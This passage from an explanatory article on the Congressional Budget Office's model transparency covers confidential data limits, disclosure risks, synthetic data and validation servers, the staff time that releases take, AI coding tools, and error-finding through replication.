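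The same report helps address the complaint about silent changes. Topiwala and Hopkins break the revision since the last edition into steps. For instance, new survey data lowered projected spending per person in 2035 by $104, while all the changes together raised it by $336. In the 2025 edition, the CBO disclosed that it had significantly changed the regression itself.

### Simplified tools

The CBO offers spreadsheets and interactive web pages for people who don't write code. In August 2018 it released a workbook on discretionary spending, and it updated the workbook in January 2025. Agencies often spend the money Congress provides for a program over several years, and the workbook lets users simulate how the CBO projects that spending for different types of programs. Another tool lets users add or remove tanks, ships, aircraft and other military units and see the effect on the Defense Department's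 operating costs. A third shows how the 2025 reconciliation act affects households at different income levels.

A congressional office can enter a bill's yearly effects on spending and revenue into the debt-service calculator and see how much interest the extra debt would add. By long-standing convention, cost estimates usually leave this interest out.

These tools are useful for quick comparisons, but users can make only the changes that the designers built in. The CBO calls the discretionary spending tool a simplified version of the model behind its baseline, so outsiders can't use it to verify a published score. They can't use the workbook on growth and interest rates to do that either.

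### What accuracy reports add

Accuracy reports compare the CBO's projections with what later happened, so they capture errors that nobody could find by reading code. In its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025, the CBO underestimated revenue by 6 percent and spending by 2 percent, according to a CBO summary from January 2026. The spending error offset part of the revenue error, and the projected deficit was too high by 0.7 percent of GDP.

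The year before, in 2024, the deficit error went the other way. The CBO underestimated revenue by 1 percent and spending by 6 percent, so its projected deficit was too low by 1.1 percent of GDP. That deficit error was about average for the CBO's budget-year projections, but the spending error was larger than usual and the revenue error smaller. A reader who looked only at the deficit would not have noticed the unusually large spending error.

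The CBO also evaluates its economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, against those of the administration and private forecasters. It says the main sources of error include turning points in the business cycle, changes in productivity growth and oil prices.

Because the CBO has posted the evaluation code and budget projections going back to the mid-1980s, outsiders can check its arithmetic or choose a different measure of error. They could test, for example, whether revenue projections tend to be too low, as they were in 2024 and 2025. But these evaluations mostly cover the baseline and the economic forecast, so they rarely show whether the CBO scored a particular bill correctly.

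### From the parts to a score

Rauh and his colleagues complained that nobody outside the CBO can trace an estimate to a final score, and gave the tariff model as an example. They wrote in Liberty Lens that the model's code is useful on its own, but that outsiders also need to know how its results enter the CBO's wider budget projections and how those projections interact with effects on the economy.

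The May slide deck answers some of this. It lists the adjustments the CBO makes to the model's output and explains that the results then go into other economic models. But it doesn't show the amount after each step for an actual estimate, such as the $3 trillion.

Outsiders know more about the baseline. The CBO publishes spending projections for individual budget accounts and more detailed files for programs such as food assistance and veterans' benefits. In 2025 it released 51 data files in all. Readers can therefore often look up what the CBO expects a program to cost without a bill, even when they cannot see how it calculated the bill's effect.

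The complaint is probably weaker for narrow proposals. A temporary rise in Medicare's payments to doctors takes fewer steps to score than a new health insurance subsidy, and the CBO has released a model for scoring such a rise. An outsider might be able to follow most of that score if the agency also disclosed the inputs it used for the bill.

The CBO's published documentation is strongest for health insurance, where the public premium model feeds into a large simulation called HISIM2. The CBO and the JCT staff use HISIM2 to estimate what kind of coverage people under 65 will have and what their premiums will be. When the CBO introduced HISIM2 in 2019, it published a description of the simulation but only segments of the code. A paper by Banthin, Hendel and colleagues explains what data on individuals the simulation uses and how analysts adjust and add to them. A CBO slide deck covers how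 it represents employers' decisions to offer insurance. But HISIM2 is not on the CBO's April 2026 list of code releases.

The CBO combines HISIM2 with separate models of taxes, Medicaid and Medicare to convert coverage estimates into budget costs. If a bill cut subsidies for marketplace insurance, an outsider could reproduce the CBO's projection of premium growth and read how the simulation treats employers, but could not run the program that estimates how many people would drop their coverage. They therefore could not test the kind of coverage assumption that Lee disputed in 2017.

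## Why can the CBO not publish everything?

Many CBO models use data that the agency may read but not disclose. The CBO's 30 January 2026 answers to Congress list three kinds: federal tax information, protected health information, and confidential or proprietary business data. Sometimes the agency could post the code without the data. In other cases, the CBO says it must also withhold the model because readers could use it to work out the secret data. This is the CBO's strongest argument for secrecy, but it applies much better to some models than to others.

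### Whose data the CBO uses

The CBO gets most of its restricted data from other federal agencies. Its employees must keep the data as confidential as the agency that supplied it must, and they face the same penalties for disclosure, according to CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021).

Tax records are among the most tightly restricted data the CBO uses. The tax code lets the CBO use them for its long-term models of Social Security and Medicare. For other work, the head of the Joint Committee on Taxation's staff can designate certain CBO employees as agents, who may then inspect tax returns without identifying the taxpayers.

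Information can become more restricted when the government gets it from a different source. For years the Education Department gave the CBO data on the incomes of students who received federal grants and loans. In 2024 the department began getting some of this information directly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which made it federal tax information. Swagel explained in his 2025 *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* that the CBO had no legal right to see it in that form and was asking Congress to change the tax code. He warned that losing this data would eventually make the agency much less able to analyse student aid.

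Business data matter most for prescription drugs. Drug makers pay rebates (partial refunds of the price) to Medicaid and to the private plans that provide Medicare's drug coverage. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid shares confidential data on these rebates with the CBO. If a maker's rebates became public, other buyers could demand the same discount and competitors could adjust their own offers.

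Agencies that share data with the CBO usually set their terms in a written agreement, and the CBO has more than 20 in force. An agreement typically names the analysts who may see the data and says how they must store them. Some require a safe, or a computer that never connects to the internet. Others limit the topics that the CBO may study. The Education Department and the Census Bureau also review the CBO's results before it can publish them or use them in a model.

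The CBO often combines data from several sources, and the combined data carries the restrictions of each one. For example, a file that links Census survey answers to tax records falls under the secrecy laws for both. An agency can also refuse a project that the law permits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics turned down one that would have used linked data, because it had promised strict confidentiality to the people it surveyed and worried about how the research would look.

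Some information is confidential even though no law requires it to be secret. Officials at other agencies tell CBO analysts informally how they would carry out a proposal, and they might stop if the CBO published what they said. The CBO also reported in 2018 that it licensed economic forecasting models from two firms and paid for access to actuaries' models of health insurance. It could hardly publish these models, since they are other companies' products.

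### More access for the CBO, but not for the public

Congress passed two laws in the autumn of 2024 to help the CBO get data. One of them, the *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (2024), removed an exception that had let agencies withhold material "the disclosure of which would be a violation of law". The CBO may now obtain such material, with or without a written agreement, if it protects the material as strictly as the law requires the supplying agency to.

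The other law, the Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act, lets agencies give the CBO a person's records without that person's written consent, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 1549, the "Congressional Budget Office Data Access Act"* (2024).

The House Budget Committee had complained that the Social Security Administration persistently delayed renewing its data agreements with the CBO. The new laws may not end these delays. Biden (2024), in *Statement on Signing the Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*, said that agencies could still negotiate written agreements about what they disclose. The CBO was still asking for the student income data in 2025, so the Data Sharing Act apparently did not override the tax code.

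Neither law lets the CBO publish more. If the agency uses its wider access to improve its models, its scores could become more accurate, but outsiders may be able to replicate fewer of the models.

Wider access to private data also means that more of it could leak if someone breaks into the CBO's systems. The agency had a security incident during the 2025 government shutdown. In its *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident*, the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of data in government, urged Congress to consider whether the CBO needed stronger safeguards before it expanded its access further.

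### How a public model can reveal secret data

The CBO didn't give Congress an example of a model that would reveal its inputs, but an example with a hypothetical drug shows how readers could work backwards from a published projection to those inputs.

Suppose Medicare patients use 1 million units of a drug with a list price of $1,000, for a total of $1 billion. The number of units and the list price are public, but the share of the price that the maker pays back is confidential. The scorekeeper's program reads this share from a secret file, multiplies it by $1 billion, and returns $600 million in rebates, which the scorekeeper publishes. Anyone can then divide $600 million by $1 billion to find the confidential share, 60 percent.

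In this case a reader could guess the formula without seeing the code, but the code matters more when the calculation has extra steps. Suppose a tenth of the rebates arrive after the end of the year, and the program counts only money that arrives in time, so the published figure is $540 million. A reader who doesn't know about the delay would put the rebate at 54 percent, while a reader with the code would know to divide the figure by 0.9 first and would get the true 60 percent.

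Readers could work out the rebate by combining the code with the published projection, even though the code itself contains no secret number. Congress needs the projection. Putting a false rebate in the public version of the code wouldn't hide the real one, because readers could try other values until the program returned the projected $540 million.

### When working backwards succeeds

Working backwards is easiest when there are few firms and few unknown numbers. Add a second drug to the example, from another maker, with 1 million units at $500 each. Ignore the delay, and suppose the scorekeeper publishes only the combined rebates of $700 million. Rebates of 60 percent on the first drug and 20 percent on the second would produce this total, but so would 50 percent and 40 percent. An ordinary reader can't tell which pair is right, only that the first drug's rebate is between 20 and 70 percent.

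The second maker knows that it paid $100 million, so it can subtract that from the total and find that its competitor paid $600 million, or 60 percent. The competitor can do the same, so a total for two firms lets each work out what the other paid.

Further projections can reveal the rebates to everyone else. Suppose the scorekeeper expects sales of the second drug to double next year at the same rebate, and projects combined rebates of $800 million. Only rebates of 60 percent and 20 percent fit both years' totals. The CBO updates many projections every year and scores many related bills, so several publications together may reveal data that one alone would not.

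The same method usually fails when there are many records. Suppose a tax model adds up the tax on 100,000 real returns, and the scorekeeper publishes 1,000 different totals from it. A reader trying to recover the incomes would have 1,000 equations and 100,000 unknowns, so countless sets of incomes would fit. Each return also contains many other numbers, such as deductions and the ages of children, which add more unknowns.

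Even in a large file, if one tax return has by far the largest income in a small state, a total for that state's high earners may reveal that income. The CBO also notes that combining a person's survey answers with outside data on local economic conditions could help someone infer where that person lives. But a scorekeeper can deal with most such cases by merging small groups in its published tables, without hiding the code.

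The CBO's argument that publishing a model could reveal its confidential inputs is convincing for a model of rebates on a few drugs but weak for a simulation based on thousands of households. The agency has posted code that prepares Medicare and Medicaid records while keeping the records private. It has not told Congress which of its other models would reveal their inputs if published.

### Summary statistics

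The fourth clause of the Show Your Work Act would require the CBO to replace restricted data with a list of variables and summary statistics. Readers could then check whether the data suit the question. For example, if a benefit depends on household income but the list includes only individual wages, the analysts must have estimated the rest. Readers could also compare the averages with other sources, but they could not reproduce the score.

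Summary statistics reveal almost nothing about any one person in a large file, but they would reveal the rebate on each of the two invented drugs. The average rebate is 40 percent, and the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average, is 20 percentage points. With only two drugs, one rebate must be 60 percent and the other 20 percent. The bill also calls for correlations with other variables, and a positive correlation between rebate and list price would show that the $1,000 drug has the 60 percent rebate.

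The bill allows the CBO to leave out statistics whose release would break the secrecy rules. For markets with few firms, that could be most of the statistics, so the public would get the least information about the models that the CBO has most reason to keep secret.

The clause requires the CBO to cite a secrecy statute, but there may be none that covers an official's informal advice or data that a private firm supplies under contract. The bill would need a separate rule for these cases.

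### Test datasets

In a 2018 essay in *National Affairs*, Matt Jensen, then director of the Open Source Policy Center at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that the scorekeepers should open their models. He pointed out, as Bloomberg View reported, that they were forbidden to share data as freely as many social scientists do. He proposed that they publish enough about each restricted dataset for outsiders to build an artificial test dataset with the same layout. Outsiders could then run the whole program, from preparing the data to the final estimate.

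A test dataset is good for finding programming mistakes because its builder knows the right answer. Suppose a tester invents ten people, four of whom qualify for a benefit. If the program counts five, something is wrong. The tester can then add harder cases, such as a person with a negative income or a couple who divorced during the year. The tester can also raise the income limit and check that the number of eligible people doesn't fall.

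Invented patient records would make the CBO's published data-preparation code more useful. One CBO repository, for instance, adds diagnoses to records from private Medicare plans. With a few hundred invented patients in the same format, outsiders could check whether the code attaches each diagnosis to the right person.

But a test dataset can't confirm an official score, and it may miss mistakes that occur only with real records, such as when two states use different codes for the same thing. The risk of a leak is low if the tester invents the records from public information, but higher if the scorekeeper bases the file on detailed statistics from a small group. A test dataset wouldn't protect the rebate on the invented drugs, because readers could still work out the rebate from the public code and the published projection.

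### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. To make a synthetic tax file, a statistician might draw an age for each invented person, then wages typical of real people that age, then deductions typical of people with that age and those wages. If the imitation is good, the file has about the right number of people just above and below an income limit, which summary statistics can't guarantee.

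Outsiders can use such a file to look for programming errors and to estimate the cost of a new policy. An estimate close to the official score suggests that the score is about right, but any gap could come from the data or from an undisclosed adjustment, as with a substitute survey. The doubt is greatest for policies that affect small or unusual groups, because the file is based on few real examples of them.

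The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, has built synthetic files with the IRS. In *A Synthetic Supplemental Public Use File of Low-Income Information Return Data*, Bowen, Bryant, Burman and colleagues (2020) created artificial records of people who had not filed a tax return, and found that the file closely matched the main features of the real data and carried a low risk of disclosure. The results are encouraging for broad estimates, but people who don't file generally have simpler finances than the business owners and investors who matter most for many tax bills.

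Synthetic data can still reveal private information. If a real file has one person with an income of $900 million, a very faithful imitation will contain someone similar. Statisticians can alter such records to hide them, but that makes the file less accurate for the highest earners, who provide a large share of tax revenue.

### Validation servers

Of the four substitutes, a validation server comes closest to full replication. It lets outsiders use real data without seeing them. A researcher typically writes a program and tests it on a synthetic file. The agency that holds the real data then runs the program, screens the results, and sends back those that are safe to release. If the scorekeeper has published its code, the researcher can submit that code to see whether it produces the official score, then change an assumption and resubmit it.

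The screening has to cover combinations of results as well as single ones. If a researcher asks for the total rebates on 50 drugs and receives $5.2 billion, then asks for the total without one of them and receives $4.6 billion, the researcher can subtract to find that drug's rebates, $600 million, even though neither total reveals it alone.

One defence is to add a random error, or noise, to each result. If the error can be up to $50 million either way, the researcher can still confirm the $5.2 billion to within about 1 percent. But the difference between the two totals could be off by up to $100 million. For the invented drug, with $1 billion in sales at list price, the researcher learns only that the rebate is between 50 and 70 percent. If that is still more than the maker is willing to reveal, the server would have to add more noise.

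A researcher could also repeat a question many times and average out the noise, so the server has to limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer. Differential privacy is a mathematical method for setting that limit. The Census Bureau adopted it for its 2020 census results and set a "privacy budget", a limit on how much the published figures can reveal in total. The CBO warned that the method would make public data less accurate and could slow its own analysis.

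*A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (Barrientos, Williams, Snoke and colleagues, 2021) tested such methods on tax data for the Urban Institute's work on a validation server. The methods worked for simple statistics but had trouble producing accurate regressions, which analysts use to estimate, for example, how people respond to a tax. An outsider could therefore probably use such a server to check how many people are eligible for a tax credit, but might get an unreliable estimate of how many of them would change their behaviour.

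The CBO might also lack the authority to run such a server. It receives restricted data for stated purposes, and checking an outsider's program may not be one of them. The IRS or another agency that owns the data would be a more natural host. For now, researchers can apply for access to some linked Census and tax data. CBO analysts have had to use the same application process, and approval takes at least four months. That is quick enough for an academic testing a model but too slow for someone checking a score before a vote. The CBO told Congress that giving independent researchers access to more data, such as tax records, could help.

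### How much of the CBO's work do the limits cover?

The CBO says that "many" of its models rely on confidential or proprietary data, but it gave no count in its January 2026 answers. In 2018 it told Congress that it regularly used "hundreds of models and other estimating techniques". By April 2026 it had posted code for more than a dozen. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to restricted data, because the CBO also cites a shortage of staff time.

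The limits seem to affect a minority of cost estimates. The CBO says it generally uses confidential data only when they are better than the alternatives, because getting them is slow and costly. A data agreement can take from less than a month to five years, so analysts use restricted data more for long-term and recurring projects than for urgent ones. The discretionary spending model, whose methods were used in roughly 40 percent of formal cost estimates in 2018, probably requires few confidential records.

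The limits on releasing confidential data matter more for large bills. The Joint Committee on Taxation builds its individual tax model around tax returns, and the CBO uses administrative records to model Medicaid, but the CBO's health insurance simulation is built around survey data on coverage. Some surveys the agency regularly uses are public, so it might be able to release more of that simulation than it has. A model built on public data may still depend on a number from a model that uses confidential data. The CBO could publish that number if readers couldn't use it to recover the confidential data.

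The number of data agreements is a poor measure of how much restricted data limits what the CBO can publish. One agreement may supply several models, and a model may use restricted data only for a minor adjustment. Counting the models that use restricted data could also mislead. If only 20 of a scorekeeper's 200 models used it, but those 20 produced the scores for taxes and health care, they could account for most of the money in its estimates.

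A better measure would record, for each major score, which inputs are restricted, which law or contract restricts them, and how much the total changes if analysts replace the restricted inputs with public data. If the change is small, the scorekeeper could publish a version that anyone can rerun and state how far it differs from the official figure. The fourth clause of the Show Your Work Act would produce part of this record.

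## Does showing the work slow the answer?

The CBO holds back some of its work partly because the data are confidential. It also cites a lack of time, because the analysts who would prepare a model for release are the same people Congress is waiting on for a score. The two tasks conflict in the days before a vote, but much less afterwards.

Keith Hall, then director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told Government Executive in 2018 that transparency was "a big strain on resources". He said the CBO had never been given a finished bill and told to take its time. "It's always a draft piece, always in a hurry," he said. The pressure has grown since, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing on Oversight of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). Committees want more help while they are drafting, and Congress more often asks for scores of bills that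 are heading for a vote without a committee markup, the session in which members amend a bill.

### What a release adds to the job

Suppose that on Tuesday a committee raises the income limit for the hypothetical $1,000 benefit and wants a new score by Thursday. The analyst changes one number in the program, reruns it, checks that the result looks sensible and sends it. The analyst already knows which of two similar survey files is current and why one line of code drops people with negative incomes.

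An outsider knows none of this, so before a release the analyst has to write it down, remove any restricted records, list the software versions, and ask a colleague to check that the program produces the published figure on another computer. If the committee changes the income limit again on Friday, the analyst has to repeat the check, because Thursday's package won't reproduce Friday's score. Someone also has to keep the package working as the data and software change.

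CBO told Congress that showing its work takes "significant time and expertise" even when the data are not confidential. It has no dedicated transparency team, and it reports that almost all its staff spend some of their time on transparency. It did not tell Congress how many hours a release takes.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published 779 cost estimates in 2025 (CBO 2026). If preparing the files behind each estimate for publication took one extra day, the total would be roughly three and a half years of one analyst's work, at 220 working days a year. If it took a week, the total would be nearly 18 years of work, more than the 15 additional employees CBO has been asking Congress to fund could do in a year. The average could be lower, since many estimates need only a small spreadsheet.

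Major economics journals require authors to supply a replication package, and Lee wants the CBO to meet the same standard. But a journal's author has a finished result, and the editor can delay publication until the package is ready. Congress won't postpone a vote because the CBO's code doesn't run on another computer. The journals' rule therefore suits the CBO's working papers and annual reports better than its scores of bills that are still changing.

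Some of the agency's work wouldn't need a package. CBO (2025) told House appropriators that its analysts reviewed 3,563 amendments to the fiscal 2025 defence bill: 752 in committee, 1,778 before the House debate and 1,033 before the Senate debate. They had to say whether each one would affect revenue or direct spending (spending that doesn't depend on annual appropriations). An analyst can often answer that by reading the amendment, so there may be no model to publish. But the reviews take up hours that analysts could spend preparing code.

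### The timeline of the 2025 reconciliation act

The CBO produced figures for the reconciliation act within days of each new draft, but the fullest account of its economic methods came out long after the vote.

| Version of the bill | What the CBO produced | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the House Budget Committee, 18 May 2025 | Partial estimate, 20 May | 2 |
| Passed by the House, 22 May | Conventional estimate, 4 June | 13 |
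| Passed by the House, 22 May | Dynamic estimate, 17 June | 26 |
| Posted by the Senate Budget Committee, 27 June | Two conventional estimates, 28 and 29 June | 1 and 2 |
| Enacted, 4 July | Conventional estimate, 21 July | 17 |
| Enacted, 4 July | Estimate including economic effects, 11 February 2026 | 222 |
| Enacted, 4 July | Paper on the economic methods, 20 February 2026 | 231 |

The first estimate left out interactions among the bill's titles, according to CBO's *Potential Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects* (2025). The House voted two days later. CBO's letter on the bill's effects on households (2025) gives 4 June as the date of the estimate for the version the House passed.

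The Senate got its figures faster. The analysts could score the new text in a day partly because they had advised Congress at every stage of the drafting. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) explains that they measured it against two baselines. The finance title, which contained the tax cuts, would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to the CBO's January baseline, but would reduce them by $0.3 trillion relative to a baseline that the committee's chairman had adjusted for current tax policy. Readers needed only a short description of the two baselines to understand the gap, which the CBO supplied within two days, and code would have added little.

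The 10 April cut-off for government and court actions also saved time. The CBO agreed on it with the Budget Committees to "focus analytical resources on reconciliation", according to its estimate of the enacted law (CBO, 2025).

The paper on the law's economic effects was a much larger job. CBO (2026) credits more than 80 people in it, at an agency with about 270 staff. Analysts could use existing models for most of the law's provisions, but they needed new methods for some, such as the changes to radio spectrum auctions. The paper appeared only nine days after the estimate it explains, so most of the long delay was in the estimate itself. Some documentation took longer. In April the CBO still listed a paper on the law's effects on work among its plans for the year. Bart, Falk and Mok (2026) later published it as *How CBO Estimated the Effects of the 2025 Reconciliation Act on the Labor Supply*.

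The economic effects changed the total by a fairly small amount. *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a research group concerned with deficits, gives the breakdown through 2034. The CBO expected a stronger economy to reduce deficits by $280 billion and higher interest rates to increase them by $405 billion, a net increase of $125 billion.

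Readers can follow parts of this analysis without any code. If federal debt rises permanently by 1 percent of GDP, the CBO expects the interest rate on ten-year Treasury notes to rise by almost 0.02 percentage points in the long run. It expects a one-percentage-point rise in that rate to reduce private investment by 4.6 percent. The extra debt would then reduce investment by about 0.02 × 4.6, or 0.09 percent a year. A critic who thinks interest rates respond twice as strongly can put the reduction at 0.18 percent. Some of these relationships were in earlier CBO papers, but the February paper brought them together and showed how the agency had applied them to this law.

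### Did the act hold up the code?

At the November 2025 hearing, Swagel blamed the slow release of code on the work of scoring the act, Liberty Lens reports. According to the House Budget Committee, he also said reconciliation had "crowded out" an update to the baseline, which the agency had not revised since 17 January.

This explanation is plausible for 2025, but Rauh and his colleagues reply that the act can't explain why the CBO posted so little in 2024. The agency's GitHub page had grown by only two models since 2023.

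The February 2026 releases partly support the critics, because the CBO posted them in the same month as its annual budget outlook. It also had 270 cost estimates in preparation on 31 December. Once the director had promised more code, the staff could evidently prepare it during a busy season. But nobody outside the agency knows how many hours this took or whether it delayed any of those estimates.

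### Ranges and preliminary figures

The CBO also leaves ranges off most scores because of the time they would take, and because there is less data on the range of possible outcomes than on averages. It can base ranges for its deficit and economic growth projections on its past errors, but it has no such record for a new kind of benefit.

The time goes into judging how uncertain inputs are linked, as the invented benefit shows. Suppose between 1.8 and 2.2 million people are eligible, and between 40 and 60 percent of them claim. Combining the two low figures gives a cost of $720 million, and combining the two high ones gives $1.32 billion. That range is too wide unless both estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. They might be, since a recession could make more people eligible and lead more of them to claim. The analyst would have to judge how strong that link is. A bill with 40 uncertain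 inputs has 780 pairs that might be linked.

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from decisions that officials have yet to make. The CBO's primer on uncertainty lists broad legislative language as a common cause. The 2022 law that required Medicare to negotiate drug prices, for example, left much of the design to the health department. The analysts had to predict how officials would identify the drugs, and past data gave them little basis for estimating the odds.

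The CBO's argument about delay is weaker when the agency has already worked out a range. The February paper estimates that an extra $100 billion of demand raises output over a year by $115 billion in the central case, $38 billion in the low case and $190 billion in the high case. The agency could publish such values alongside a score without much delay, even if it never combined them into a range for the whole bill.

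The law requires the CBO to score a bill only after a committee has approved it, so members may debate and amend it without a score. Representative Glenn Grothman asked whether the CBO could publish preliminary figures for major bills before committees considered them. The CBO answered that its early advice is often piecemeal, covers several options, or concerns text that has since changed, and that preparing it for release would take more time and staff. The CBO keeps its advice on private drafts confidential so that members can revise the drafts, but once a proposal is public, the agency shares its preliminary figures with any member who asks.

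The CBO's partial estimate of 20 May suggests a clear warning can solve some of these problems. The CBO said the estimate left out interactions between titles, which came to only about $3 billion of the $3.4 trillion total in the final law. Members therefore probably lost little by getting the figure early. Overlaps within a title can matter more, as they did for food assistance in the House bill.

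### Does reusable code save time later?

Rauh and his colleagues expect openness to reduce the CBO's costs eventually. If analysts wrote code that outsiders could follow, their successors would spend less time deciphering or rewriting it. Turnover is also a problem when documentation is slow. Two of the people credited in the February paper had left the agency by the time it came out.

The savings depend on how often analysts reuse a model. Suppose they need 15 days to prepare it for release and one day to update the package after each use, but the tidier code saves them three days per use. The net saving is two days per use, so the agency has saved time overall by the eighth use. That takes eight months for a model that analysts use monthly and eight years for one they use annually. The agency never recovers the preparation time for a model it uses on a single bill. The CBO says it builds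 new models every year and updates many others often, which makes some of them poor candidates for release.

There is little direct evidence on these savings. Representative Blake Moore asked Swagel whether more frequent baseline updates would make each one easier. Swagel said they probably would, although sharp changes would still occur. The February paper provides better evidence about written documentation. The analysts clearly saved some writing by describing only the new methods in detail and referring readers to earlier papers, some more than a decade old, for the existing ones.

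The CBO could get most of these benefits by keeping tidy code and good notes for its own use. Publication would mainly add pressure to do so, along with outside readers who might report mistakes.

### Publishing later, or publishing less

As a compromise, the agency could issue the score first and the replication package after the vote, much as the CBO now does with its detailed reports on appropriation bills. Analysts could save a copy of the program and its inputs on the day of the score and clean them up later. Outsiders would see the package too late to influence that vote, but they could still challenge an assumption before the agency used it again. They might catch errors like the CBO's overestimate of the effect of the health insurance mandate, which lasted for years.

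Such a rule would need a fixed deadline. The CBO sent House appropriators the document with the count of defence-bill amendments on 16 May 2025, but the public didn't see it for nearly a year. CBO (2026) explains that the committee had asked it to wait until the official hearing record was public, so the delay wasn't due to a shortage of analysts.

Rauh and his colleagues suggest starting with recurring reports, such as the ten-year budget outlook. The CBO knows the schedule well in advance and reuses much of the code, so the work is more likely to be worthwhile. But a complete package for the outlook could be harder to prepare than one for most bills, because the outlook draws on models from across the agency, including some with restricted data. Starting with recurring reports would also leave out the scores of individual bills, which critics most want to check.

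Rauh and his colleagues also suggest a size threshold for replication packages. The House already requires a dynamic estimate, where practicable, for any bill with a gross budget effect above 0.25 percent of GDP in any year of the ten-year window. Their threshold would be lower, perhaps 0.1 percent, or roughly $30 billion a year in today's economy, and they would lower it further as the CBO posted more models.

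Treating each title of the reconciliation act as a separate bill shows how the two thresholds would work. On net figures, the armed services title costs $150 billion over ten years and peaks at about $45 billion in 2027, so it would exceed the lower threshold but not the higher one. The homeland security title costs $129 billion over the decade but never more than about $25 billion in one year, so it would fall below both, though an added threshold for the ten-year total would cover it.

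A size threshold would spare the CBO from preparing packages for hundreds of small estimates, for which a written explanation is often enough. It would also concentrate the work on large bills, which analysts often have to score in a hurry. Congress could avoid adding to that rush by combining the threshold with a deadline after enactment. A 90-day limit would have required a package for the reconciliation act by 2 October 2025, more than six weeks before the hearing at which members complained about the missing code.

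### What AI coding tools change

Preparing a model for release involves a lot of routine programming and writing, and CBO staff already use AI for both. The agency let staff experiment with ChatGPT in July 2023 and began evaluating GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, that November. All staff now have access to two secure AI platforms, which they use for tasks such as writing code and documentation and summarizing draft bills. The CBO did not tell Congress how much time this saves.

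AI agents should make releases much less work, which would weaken the CBO's argument about staff time. An agent can run a program on a clean computer, find out why it fails, fix it, and repeat the test each time a committee changes the bill. But it can't document a judgement that nobody recorded. If an analyst spoke to an expert and then settled on an estimate of 80 railway spills a year, the analyst still has to write that down. Someone at the agency also has to take responsibility for deciding that a release won't reveal confidential data.

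The CBO says it would need substantial resources to make many of its models suitable for people outside the agency. But outside researchers with AI coding tools can now understand messy, poorly documented code far faster than before, so the CBO could release rougher code and still help them.

Grothman and Representative Addison McDowell asked about an AI platform, trained on the CBO's data and models, that would give congressional offices quick, informal estimates. The CBO said it had not yet considered building one. The platform would need specialist engineers, money for maintenance, and safeguards to keep confidential data from leaking. It could give members figures much earlier in the drafting of a bill, but they could check those figures only if the platform ran models that the CBO had published and listed the inputs behind each answer.

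## Would open models improve scores or help lawmakers game them?

Open models would probably both improve scores and help lawmakers game them. Outsiders would catch mistakes and weak assumptions that the CBO's staff had missed, but drafters could more easily search for wording that scores well without saving money. The benefits are better documented than the harm. In the clearest cases of gaming, lawmakers exploit budget rules that anyone can read, so hiding the models' code does little to prevent this kind of gaming.

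### Finding mistakes

Economists often cite a spreadsheet error to show why access to files matters. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries' economies shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year when public debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP. Politicians used the finding to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce it from public data, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, which they sent him. One formula left out five of the 20 countries. In 2013, Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin calculated that the economies had instead grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year.

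The faulty formula explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from missing years for some countries and from giving every country equal weight, so that one very bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake but defended their weighting. Readers of the article could have questioned the weighting, but they needed the spreadsheet to see how much it changed the result.

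Larger studies suggest such mistakes are common. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, checked 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. It reproduced the results of more than 85 percent but found coding errors in about a quarter. If the CBO's code had errors at the same rate, about six of its 25 public repositories would contain one. The true number may be lower because the agency reviews its code before release. Many coding errors also don't change the conclusion.

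Secret data limit what outsiders can check. Miloš Fišar and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of articles that the journal *Management Science* had published after it began requiring authors to share their files. When they could get the data and software, they at least largely reproduced more than 95 percent of the articles. But 29 percent of the articles used some data they could not get, and the success rate across all the articles was 68 percent.

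Anyone who finds a problem in CapTax, CBO's capital tax model, can report it publicly on GitHub or propose a fix. CBO says it will respond "as its workload permits". It tells users to run the program unchanged first and confirm that the results match the files supplied.

### Building on the code and testing its assumptions

CapTax calculates how heavily federal taxes fall on a new investment. If an investment earns 10 percent before tax and 8 percent after it, the effective tax rate is 20 percent. The model calculates this rate by industry, asset type, legal form of the business and source of finance. To see the effect of a new policy, a user copies a file of tax rules, changes the relevant numbers and runs the program again.

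These rates don't show how much money the government would collect. But the Budget Lab at Yale used the CapTax code to build an open-source model that simulates how a policy would affect revenue and who would bear the tax, according to Representative Smucker's question in CBO's answers to Congress. The lab thus turned a tool for studying investment incentives into one that could help estimate a bill's cost.

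Outsiders can also compare CapTax with the *Cost-of-Capital-Calculator*, an independent program that estimates the same kind of tax rate. It is part of the Policy Simulation Library, a collection of open-source policy models with common transparency standards. If the two programs give different rates for a machine or a building, anyone can look for the reason in the code.

The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) investigates two other open models in the same way. Yale's Tax-Simulator and the library's Tax-Calculator both apply tax law to a sample of taxpayers, and the paper tests them on 11 hypothetical tax changes. One change would make people pay Social Security tax on all their earnings instead of only the first $184,500. Yale's model estimated a ten-year revenue gain of $2.40 trillion, and Tax-Calculator estimated $2.86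 trillion.

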